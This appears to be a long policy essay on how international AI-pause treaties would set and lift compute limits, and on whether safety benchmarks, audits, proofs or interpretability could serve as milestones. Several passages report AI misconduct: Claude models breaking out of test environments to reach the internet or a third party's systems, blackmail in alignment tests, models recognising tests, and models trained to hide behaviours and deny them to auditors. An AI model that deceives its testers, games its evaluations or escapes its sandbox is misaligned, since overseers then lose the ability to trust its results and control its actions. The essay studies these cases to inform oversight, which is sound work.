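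Under the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, a council of fifteen states, with one vote each, would decide on changes to the compute limit. The head of the technical staff would propose a new limit, and the council would try to reach consensus. If it failed after 24 hours, a simple majority of the members voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats but no veto, so the rules would allow the limit to rise even if both the United States and China objected.

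An exception to the limit, which the MIRI draft also allows, would need the votes of two-thirds of the council, and the head of the technical staff would have to judge the activity safe. Raising the limit for every developer in the world requires only a simple majority and no finding about safety, which seems backwards.

Ending the treaty's ban on superintelligence would be much harder, because it would take an amendment, which any single state could block. But if the council recommends the amendment to all parties, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

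In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council raise the limit or repeal the ban on superintelligence. The United States and China would initially make the council's decisions by consensus, so together they could do either without anyone else's consent. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It should work well when only one government is under pressure, but it would do nothing if both governments wanted larger models at the same time. They could then relax the limits without breaking the agreement, because the four suggested conditions are not in the articles.

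Under both treaties, technical staff would run tests that mainly measure what models can do, which is the evidence needed for lowering the limit. Neither treaty gives anyone the job of assessing whether alignment research has succeeded. The technical body would start with seven divisions, for work such as tracking chips, controlling research and checking legal compliance. None is for alignment, though the body's head could create one. The book's version also lets states contribute money to alignment research but doesn't require it.

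Miotti's agency would have both the scientific task and the power to act on it. But it doesn't exist, and the treaty obliges states only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Until it existed, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold themselves. In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil call the international body MAGIC (Multinational AGI Consortium) and make setting and updating the threshold one of its main roles.

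Barnett and Scher don't say who would judge whether the condition has been met. Their paper's summary requires "the field" to achieve justified confidence, while the chapter on the long halt requires "humanity" to have it. These two groups could easily disagree. Alignment researchers might become confident years before most governments did, or governments under economic pressure might become confident while the researchers were still worried. FLI's statement doesn't name a judge either, though its two conditions require both scientists and the public to agree.

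### If the evidence never comes

In all these plans except the 2023 letter, the limit stays in place by default. Barnett and Scher say the halt should last as long as people need, "be that years, decades, or centuries". The MIRI agreement and the book's treaty are both of "unlimited duration". Review conferences every three years would examine whether each was achieving its purposes, all of which concern preventing superintelligence. The closest either text comes to a condition for lifting the limit is a phrase in the preamble about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

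Read strictly, these two treaties have no provision for lifting the limit, though states could amend them like any other treaty. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, so they do not want a permanent ban. They chose a form that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

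ControlAI uses the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* as a design standard, meaning the measures should be strong enough to prevent superintelligence for at least that long. Nothing in the plan's summary makes this a time limit after which the prohibition ends. Some newer proposals do include a timeframe. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the *AI 2040* essay, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Miotti was still calling for an outright prohibition in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

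Some plans also let states withdraw for reasons unrelated to safety research. Under either MIRI-style treaty, a state could withdraw with a year's notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

Appendix B of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of a weaker arrangement for the first stage. The American government would ask companies to stop training above the cap, urge other countries to do the same, and warn those countries that the American pause "may be lifted" if they refused. The threat might persuade some governments to join, but if it failed, the pause could end without any scientific progress.

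Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their plan. If world leaders suspected that a covert project was close to superintelligence, they would have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, whether or not anyone had learned how to align it.

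## The objection that the conditions are too vague

Many critics of these plans complain that nobody could tell when the field had met the conditions. Most of these complaints are about FLI's October 2025 statement, which more than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement's scientific condition is a single phrase: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

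### What the phrase leaves open

The phrase does not specify which scientists count. They could be everyone who publishes on AI or only those who study alignment, and they may or may not include employees of AI companies. Company researchers know the most about the largest models, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark writes that somebody at one of the top companies would have signed but feared the professional consequences.

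It also isn't clear how many scientists have to agree. "Broad" could mean two-thirds or 95%. For now the choice of threshold would probably make no difference. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China, and expects contradictory answers and no clear majority.

The claim that scientists have to agree on is just as vague. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though not zero. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) summarised FLI's poll as support for waiting until superhuman AI is "proven" safe, a stricter standard than consensus. In *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast debate about the statement, Tegmark would have been happy to start with just a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government, which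 is a light requirement. A scientist could easily accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Finally, "it" could mean any superintelligence or one particular design. Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan. He imagined a model that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a model by about 2030, saw nothing inherently dangerous in it, and wondered why it wouldn't count as superintelligent. Scientists might agree that this model was safe without knowing whether the next one would be.

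### Whether any evidence could settle the question

Ball mainly objects that no evidence could satisfy a condition like FLI's, because nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for statements that engineers can check, such as that the turbine blades conform to a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Ball would like the same for AI, with named tests and a passing score. Ball thinks that if enough credible people supported such a test, the companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

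Ball also argues that the condition is circular, because researchers would have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and the ban forbids that. Governments could make an exception for one approved group, but that group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. This is why Ball objected to the conditional part of the statement in particular. Zvi reports that Ball would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that FLI added the condition to win over people like Ball.

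Tegmark replies that the vagueness was deliberate. He says the statement was meant to show that most people oppose a race to superintelligence, and that experts could work out the legal wording once the political will existed. He points out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answers that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

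Tegmark's reply seems right to me as a defence of a public statement, because too simple a test would have split the signatories before they had agreed on anything.

 

That defence doesn't cover a treaty, because a treaty is where experts are supposed to settle the wording. Miotti's phrase "compelling evidence" appears in an article of a draft treaty, so it has to work as law.

Zvi also defends the statement by arguing that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own reckoning a sensible ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. Supporters of a compute limit can't use this argument, because the MIRI draft would forbid ordinary frontier training from the first day, however far away superintelligence was.

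Tegmark also argues that the burden of proof should lie with whoever wants to proceed, as it does for new medicines. Companies would have to persuade independent experts that their superintelligence wouldn't kill people, so politicians wouldn't have to explain how it might. He gives the example of nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

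This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of danger before accepting any restriction. It is a weaker answer to Ball, because a burden of proof settles only who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a treaty also needs a standard of proof. Reactor engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they know a lot about how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network. Tegmark and three students tried to calculate the risk for one popular approach to controlling superintelligence, and found that control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, since nobody has a superintelligence to check it against.

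The medicine analogy also relies on an applicant who has to make the case for approval. Tegmark was describing licensing, and Ball remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. When a condition applies to the whole field, no company has to show that it has been met, so a treaty would have to assign someone to assemble the evidence.

Ball's change of mind shows that people can sometimes name the decisive evidence in advance. In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but said that a model capable of deliberate, reflective reasoning would be a reason to reconsider. OpenAI released such a model, o1, at about the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball then took the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons more seriously, and supported a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. However, one demonstration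 was enough in this case because the question was what models can do, and no single demonstration can show that a model will never do something.

### A limit that outlasts its reasons

If "broad consensus" means agreement among nine in ten scientists, slightly more than a tenth of them can keep the limit in place indefinitely. FLI also requires strong public buy-in. A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

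People could block the change for reasons other than safety. Ball imagined asking the US Supreme Court whether a future GPT-7 would take over the world, and expected all nine justices to vote no. A panel that included union representatives and was asked a looser question about jobs and danger might reject the same model. Tegmark agreed that such decisions could become very political, and said that people had signed the statement for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about national security, and several religious leaders about human dignity.

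Finke notes that people who want to keep the limit could also spend money to defend it. If lifting the limit required a period without serious AI incidents, they could even cause an incident.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that moratoria on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on AI at 10% to 50%, and thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

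Ishual and colleagues, in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, answer this objection in defence of a similar one-sentence statement. They point out that no law is permanent, and that if scientists and the public come to favour lifting a ban, somebody will argue for lifting it and eventually win. But they concede that this could happen long after the scientists had agreed, citing nuclear power and American drug regulation as examples. Scott Alexander likewise concedes in *Pause For Thought* that although regulation usually prevents bad things, it prevents good things too.

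Their answer is more convincing for a national law than for a treaty. A legislature can repeal a law by majority vote, whereas under the MIRI agreement either the United States or China could keep the limit in place on its own.

How much it matters if a limit lasts too long depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is without one. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, a figure Ball later said was made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if governments did nothing. Ten unnecessary years without better medicines would be a terrible waste if Ball's figure were right, but a small sacrifice if Tegmark's were.

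Some politicians would rather have no condition at all. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This sounds simpler than FLI's version, but if the ban covers only minds beyond our control, a company could argue that its superintelligence is controllable and therefore legal. Somebody would still have to decide whether it was controllable. The full text of the bill was not yet public and may be more precise.

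### A limit that ends too soon

Vague wording can also help people who want to lift the limit early. A government under pressure from industry could appoint a panel of sympathetic scientists and call their agreement a consensus. No one involved would have to be dishonest. Tegmark pointed out that the makers of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, would not have sold it if they had known it caused severe birth defects.

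A precise condition would make it harder to declare success by choosing a sympathetic panel. But it would also give developers a fixed target, which they could technically meet without making their models safe.

Suppose a treaty promised to raise the limit once a capable model had survived 3,000 hours of attacks by well-rewarded testers, none of whom could get harmful output from it on all ten test cases. That condition is precise, and Finke describes a system that met it in a closed trial. Within five days of its developers opening the challenge to the public, however, several people had found strategies that worked on all ten cases. The closed trial had measured how well the system withstood one group of testers for a limited time, but governments would need to know how well it would withstand everyone else.

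The developers in that case were not under a compute limit that passing the test would lift. A company under such a limit would have billions of dollars depending on the result, and so a strong incentive to train its model on cases very like the ten in the test.

This is a reason to distrust any single test, but I would not count it in favour of vague conditions.

Because the trial had definite terms, outsiders could see what it had left out, and the public challenge then exposed the weakness. If the condition had been "compelling evidence", the developers could have presented the closed trial as part of that evidence, and critics would have had no agreed standard to judge it by.

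### An agreement with no foreseeable end

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell how it will end. Finke reports that some people see the lack of an agreed exit as a barrier to any treaty. A government's view of AI is likely to change faster than its view of most other subjects, so it will want a plausible way out. If the treaty doesn't offer one, a government that changes its mind is more likely to cheat.

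Clearer conditions for ending a pause would not persuade everyone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a conditional pause fails for lack of trust, since Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Inspections would have to address that problem, because clearer wording could not. But vague wording makes the distrust worse, because each government can suspect the other of planning to interpret the conditions to suit itself.

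The same worry underlies a dispute about MIRI's agreement. Supporters of a rival proposal, Plan A, complain that the agreement has no exit plan. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Defenders of MIRI's agreement reply that it creates a body with the power to change the rules, which can decide on an exit once researchers have produced credible safety cases. They add that a detailed exit plan written today would be mostly pretence, because those decision-makers will know far more than anyone does now.

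Today's negotiators would probably choose the wrong tests, as the defenders say, but they could still write down who will choose the tests, by when, and what happens if those people fail to agree. MIRI's agreement leaves the decision to the United States and China, so every other country would be accepting a limit that two foreign governments could keep or lift as they pleased.

Supporters of Plan A also complain that MIRI's agreement would slow safety research on today's kinds of AI. If so, the later decision-makers might not be much better informed after all.

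Waiting also carries a risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the world's stock of compute keeps growing during a pause, even if everyone complies, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In one example, a rival is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. It could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Governments that put off the decision may therefore have much less warning of cheating when they make it. Plan A has the same problem during its five-year pause, and the science may not be ready by its restart date.

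Finke proposes a compromise. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The signatories would need to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives governments a date to plan around and leaves the details to better-informed people. But a government that wanted to end the limit could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

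### What better drafting can cure

Negotiators could remove much of the vagueness quite easily. For example, a treaty could raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP when 40 members of a named panel of 50 judge that models trained within the new limit have less than a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people in the next ten years. Governments might argue for months about the numbers, but the treaty would specify which scientists must agree, how many of them, on what claim and about which systems.

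Careful drafting can also fix plain mistakes. Finke imagines asking an expert council how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years, and ending the agreement if the likelihood is "substantially lower with the agreement in place" than without it. Read literally, this would end the agreement when it was substantially reducing the risk. Finke presumably meant the opposite, and the wording would be easy to correct.

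Clearer wording could not supply the evidence that the panel of 50 would need. If Ball and Tegmark were the only members, their average estimate would be about 45%, which neither of them believes. Clearer definitions might narrow the gap a little, but Zvi reports that the two also disagree about the nature of intelligence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that it may be difficult or impossible to know when AI development will reach a "point of no return". Even if a treaty defined that point precisely, governments could pass it without noticing.

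When a condition is vague because researchers don't know enough to make it precise, an exact number can make a guess look like a measurement. Negotiators would do better to ask the panel a narrower question. Nobody can yet calculate how likely a superintelligence is to kill people, but researchers can train a model to deceive its testers and test whether a new method detects the deception.

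## What makes a milestone usable

A milestone can be clear but useless. For example, "the limit rises after five years" is unambiguous, but it would raise the limit whether or not anyone had learned to make AI safer. Finke (2026) uses four tests to grade seven types of condition for relaxing the limit. Together, the tests describe what a good condition has to do.

### Finke's four tests

*Accuracy* is how closely the condition tracks whether a higher limit would be safe. An inaccurate condition might lift the limit while larger models are still dangerous, or keep it in place long after they are safe.

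*Verifiability* is how easily the signatories can tell that somebody has met the condition, without having to take a rival's word for it.

*Preservation of sovereignty* is how much of the decision stays with the signatories. An expert council might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from a government, or be more or less cautious overall. Finke expects states to see letting a council decide as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

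*Precedent* is whether existing treaties have used a similar condition.

Finke takes the tests in that order, and putting accuracy first makes sense because the paper assumes an agreement that limits compute. Finke thinks a limit on dangerous capabilities themselves might need no relaxation condition, because it would forbid only what is dangerous. A compute limit also forbids harmless models, so governments have to rely on the condition to judge when the limit has become unnecessary. If the condition is inaccurate, verifying it only helps them agree to relax the limit at the wrong time.

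Putting precedent last is also reasonable, since AI develops much faster than the problems most treaties deal with. The ranking of sovereignty is more debatable, because an accurate condition achieves nothing in a treaty that nobody signs. A negotiator facing reluctant governments might have to put sovereignty first and accept some loss of accuracy.

### The seven types and their grades

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
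|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| An extraordinary-events clause | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A new global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Sufficient progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deferral to a later specification | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

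An agreement with no end condition is right to limit compute while larger models are dangerous, but it would keep the limit after the danger has passed, so a medium grade for accuracy seems fair. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it has to end while states can still enforce the agreement. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China, or any similar pair of rivals, could sustain a pause for only 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they also did matching safety research that each could verify.

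Under an extraordinary-events clause, each state judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave, which explains the high grade for sovereignty and the low one for verifiability. The medium grade for precedent looks too low, because this clause is more common than a fixed term in the treaties Finke surveys. The clause is no use as a milestone, since it lets one country leave without any finding about the science.

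Creating a global AI project gets a medium grade for accuracy, which seems generous. Finke says such a project would reduce the risks only indirectly, by freeing resources for safety, and would still need rules about when to go further. The high grade for verifiability is fair if the condition is only that the project exists, but Scher and colleagues want it to proceed "with due caution", which is much harder to check.

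Under deferral, the signatories agree on the limit now and decide later what condition would lift it. Finke's precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left binding restrictions to a later protocol. An AI treaty would instead impose the restrictions immediately and postpone the decision on when to lift them, which governments may find much harder to accept. Accuracy and verifiability can't be assessed until the signatories choose the condition.

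The table's most doubtful grade is the high one for verifying an absence of incidents. Finke cites a repository that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which it attributed to malicious actors. At that rate nobody could meet a condition of zero incidents, so a treaty would need a severity threshold, and officials would have to decide which incidents exceeded it. The two best-known public databases define an incident slightly differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which also warns that people systematically underreport AI harms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cautions that its counts reflect who publishes reports and can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

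Even a company looking for incidents can miss them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment. In September it disclosed a fourth case, which the first search had missed. It found this one through a wider search, which Infosecurity Magazine puts at 481 million transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. If a treaty had required six months without a break-in, an inspector relying on Anthropic's public record in June would have found no break-in.

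The accuracy of this condition is also questionable, because any incidents under a compute limit would come from models within the limit. Finke concedes that a period without incidents might provide little evidence about larger models.

### Why accuracy and verifiability pull apart

Progress in preparedness, the type that includes scientific milestones, is the only type with a high grade for accuracy. Its medium grade for verifiability covers very different conditions, from mathematical proofs that a system is safe to reports from each government on how it would handle job losses and international tension caused by advanced AI. Anyone can check that a government has submitted its report, but the report is weak evidence that a larger model would be safe.

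Governments want to know how models that don't exist yet will behave in situations nobody has tried. A milestone that specified this behaviour would be accurate, but they couldn't check it directly. Test results on existing models are easy to check, but a milestone based on them is accurate only if the results predict how future models will behave.

Several steps often separate what a test measures from the harm it is meant to track. A tester might count how often a model refuses harmful requests, use that count to estimate how much harmful text the model would produce for real users, and then treat the estimate as a measure of harm in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls these proxy chains, and points out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. The paper reviewed 210 safety benchmarks,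 which are standard sets of test tasks with scoring rules. It found that 170 tested only for known risks, in ways fixed in advance, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm.

These choices make benchmarks easy to run and compare, which helps with verification. But they also leave out much of what a government would care about when deciding whether to allow larger models, such as rare disasters and kinds of failure nobody has seen before.

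### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this by giving each of several dozen models a general capability score, based on the main pattern in its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on capability and on the safety benchmark, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

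About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 0.83 with training compute.

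A milestone would be counterproductive if it were based on a benchmark where better training methods raise scores even without any safety research. As training methods improved, models within the compute limit would score higher, and the treaty would then raise the limit in response to progress that is a reason to lower it.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the topic. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, and a measure that isolates the calibration error would sound equally reasonable in a treaty. But in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 0.20.

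Some benchmarks measure something separate from capability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a correlation of −0.67, and usually somewhat easier to manipulate into harmful answers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to act dangerously when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. These benchmarks are better candidates for a milestone because developers can't pass them just by building a more capable model.

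They can sometimes pass with a worse one, though. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but that score measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so it doesn't distinguish refusing from trying and failing. Another benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did, and the same model labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. R-Judge's main score hardly penalises this. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. A milestone therefore has to require a minimum level of capability as well as a safety score, as Finke's sample conditions do.

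Newer work suggests the problem is widespread. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one popular bias test correlated more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

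A concept like bias may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, if a treaty required "low bias" or "safe behaviour" without naming the test, each side could find a respectable benchmark that supported its position.

### Gaming a condition from both sides

The obvious strategy for developers who want a higher limit is to train for the test. They can do this without being dishonest, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on good responses to thousands of similar scenarios reduced this to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate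 audits.

The researchers also trained a model on a much smaller set of conversations in which it advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas. This model did about as well on the original tests and better on a broader alignment assessment. A certifier who saw only the original test results could not have told which model was better aligned.

Opponents of a higher limit can exploit the conditions for raising it too. An absence of incidents is the easiest condition to exploit because both sides can do it. Developers can hide incidents, and opponents, as Finke warns, can cause them. One staged incident might be enough to restart the required incident-free period. If every signatory has to submit a report on its preparations, any government can block the increase by not submitting one. If a particular country has to join a global AI project, it can block the increase by refusing. Finke notes that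 this country would gain considerable influence over how long the agreement lasted.

Opponents can also seriously undermine a scientific milestone without faking anything. They can refuse to provide models for testing, or respond to each success by proposing another risk that the test doesn't cover. They will often be right about the risk, which makes this tactic hard to distinguish from honest caution.

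The two kinds of gaming need different precautions. Testers can make it harder to train for the test by keeping some cases secret and writing new ones after developers submit their work. To prevent obstruction, the treaty must define a pass in advance and avoid conditions that a single party can block by doing nothing. These precautions partly conflict, because testers who can write new cases can also make them unreasonably hard.

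### How much a pass should count

Even a test that nobody games will sometimes give the wrong result. It may fail an alignment method that works or pass one that doesn't, and the second error matters far more than most people would guess.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts think a new method has a 30% chance of being sound, and that the test passes 90% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 such methods, 270 of the 300 sound ones would pass, as would 140 of the 700 unsound ones. So 270 of the 410 methods that pass would be sound, and a pass raises the chance that a method is sound from 30% to 66%. If governments raised the limit after every pass, they would be relying on an unsound method about one time in three.

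If the testers cut the false-pass rate from 20% to 2%, only 14 unsound methods would pass, and the chance that a method that passed was sound would rise to 95%. If they instead made the test pass every sound method, but it still passed 20% of unsound ones, that chance would rise only to 68%.

The result also depends on how likely the method was to be sound in the first place:

| False-pass rate | Starting chance 10% | Starting chance 30% | Starting chance 60% |
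|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 19% | 48% | 76% |
| 20% | 33% | 66% | 87% |
| 2% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

If a test has a false-pass rate of 20%, a sceptic and an optimist would still disagree widely after seeing a pass. They would disagree much less if the rate were 2%, so a strict test also makes it easier for governments with different views to reach a decision together.

The top row uses a measured figure, though from a slightly different task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the best tools, it guessed correctly in 58% of runs and missed the behaviour in the other 42%. It did far better on some models than others, and its advantage over ordinary questioning largely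 disappeared on the models whose training made them hardest to audit. A stronger investigator might miss less, but this one knew that there was something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't.

Field-wide milestones are also more prone to false passes, because many groups will try to meet them and one success may be enough. If ten unsound methods each have a 20% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. If each has a 2% chance, it is still 18%. A treaty should therefore count failed attempts as well as successes, and require a second test before anyone acts on a pass. The second test helps only if it has different weaknesses from the first.

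Adding more cases to the same test may not help at all. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned one would write insecure code 1% of the time, passing 1,000 tests reduces the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. If a misaligned model could likewise recognise every test, it would pass all 1,000, and the odds would still be even.

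This kind of evaluation awareness can raise the false-pass rate as models improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows mathematically that if audits catch a smaller share of failures as AI systems grow, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. Testers can estimate the false-pass rate by planting known faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but the estimate applies only to the models tested, so testers would need to repeat it each time the compute limit rose.

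## Technical milestones that could be written down, and where the science stands

There is no agreed list of technical milestones for AI safety. Even in Plan A, one of the most detailed proposals for a slowdown, the milestones seem tentative. The website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lists its verification plan and its strategy for scaling capabilities under policies, but its alignment roadmap under "Speculative Analysis".

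It is still worth trying to write down some milestones before a treaty exists. Carlsmith thinks an international system that can both halt AI progress and approve further steps is harder to design than one that can only halt it. If the halt can't last very long, governments may soon need to know how to approve the next step.

Finke sketches proofs, interpretability and resistance to misuse as possible technical milestones, without recommending any of them. Blind audits and alignment training that carries over to new situations are other candidates.

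### Proofs of safe behaviour

One milestone could be showing that an AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or that the probability of its doing so is below a stated bound. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extracting a neural network's learned algorithms from its weights, then proving mathematically that those algorithms meet a set of safety requirements. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, generalises the idea. It needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

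This milestone is easier to test than any other candidate, because a proof-checking program either accepts the proof or rejects it. A government that doubts the result can rerun the check on its own computers. Finke suggests requiring proofs for a class of AI systems that would provide a significant fraction of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. Without such a requirement, someone could meet the milestone by proving that a trivial system, such as a thermostat, is safe.

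The most impressive recent result is about ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and those for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

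A neural network wrote these proofs, but none of them proves anything about a neural network. Engineers designed the structure of the libraries and "memory error" has an exact definition, but nobody designed the structure of a large model's weights or has a formal definition of deceiving a user. Making proofs easier to write does help Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, since writing them was going to be a huge job. But the plan's first step, extracting the algorithms, is as hard as before, and Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

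Even a valid proof would cover only what the specification covers. If researchers proved that a model never outputs anything on a list of dangerous instructions, the model might still output something dangerous that nobody had thought to list.

### Interpretability that accounts for a model's outputs

Tegmark and Omohundro's first step belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A long-standing aim of the field is to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses to compute its outputs, and to learn when each one arises. If the list were complete and people could understand every item, a plan to deceive them would have to appear on it. Finke's version of the milestone would be met when researchers can explain the outputs of a model above some capability level with an exhaustive set of intelligible features. Finke adds that the field has no agreed way to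 make this precise.

An obvious test would be to rebuild the model's internal activity from the listed features and measure how much is lost. Researchers have tried this with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes spending the first half of 2024 with a team at Google DeepMind trying to improve such scores, but learning little. The team learned more by using the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody understood, but simpler methods were better at detecting a concept that researchers already had in mind. This is a problem for the milestone, because a certifier looking for deception already has a concept in mind.

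Two of the leading teams have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially from its long-standing aim of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding out why a model misbehaved.

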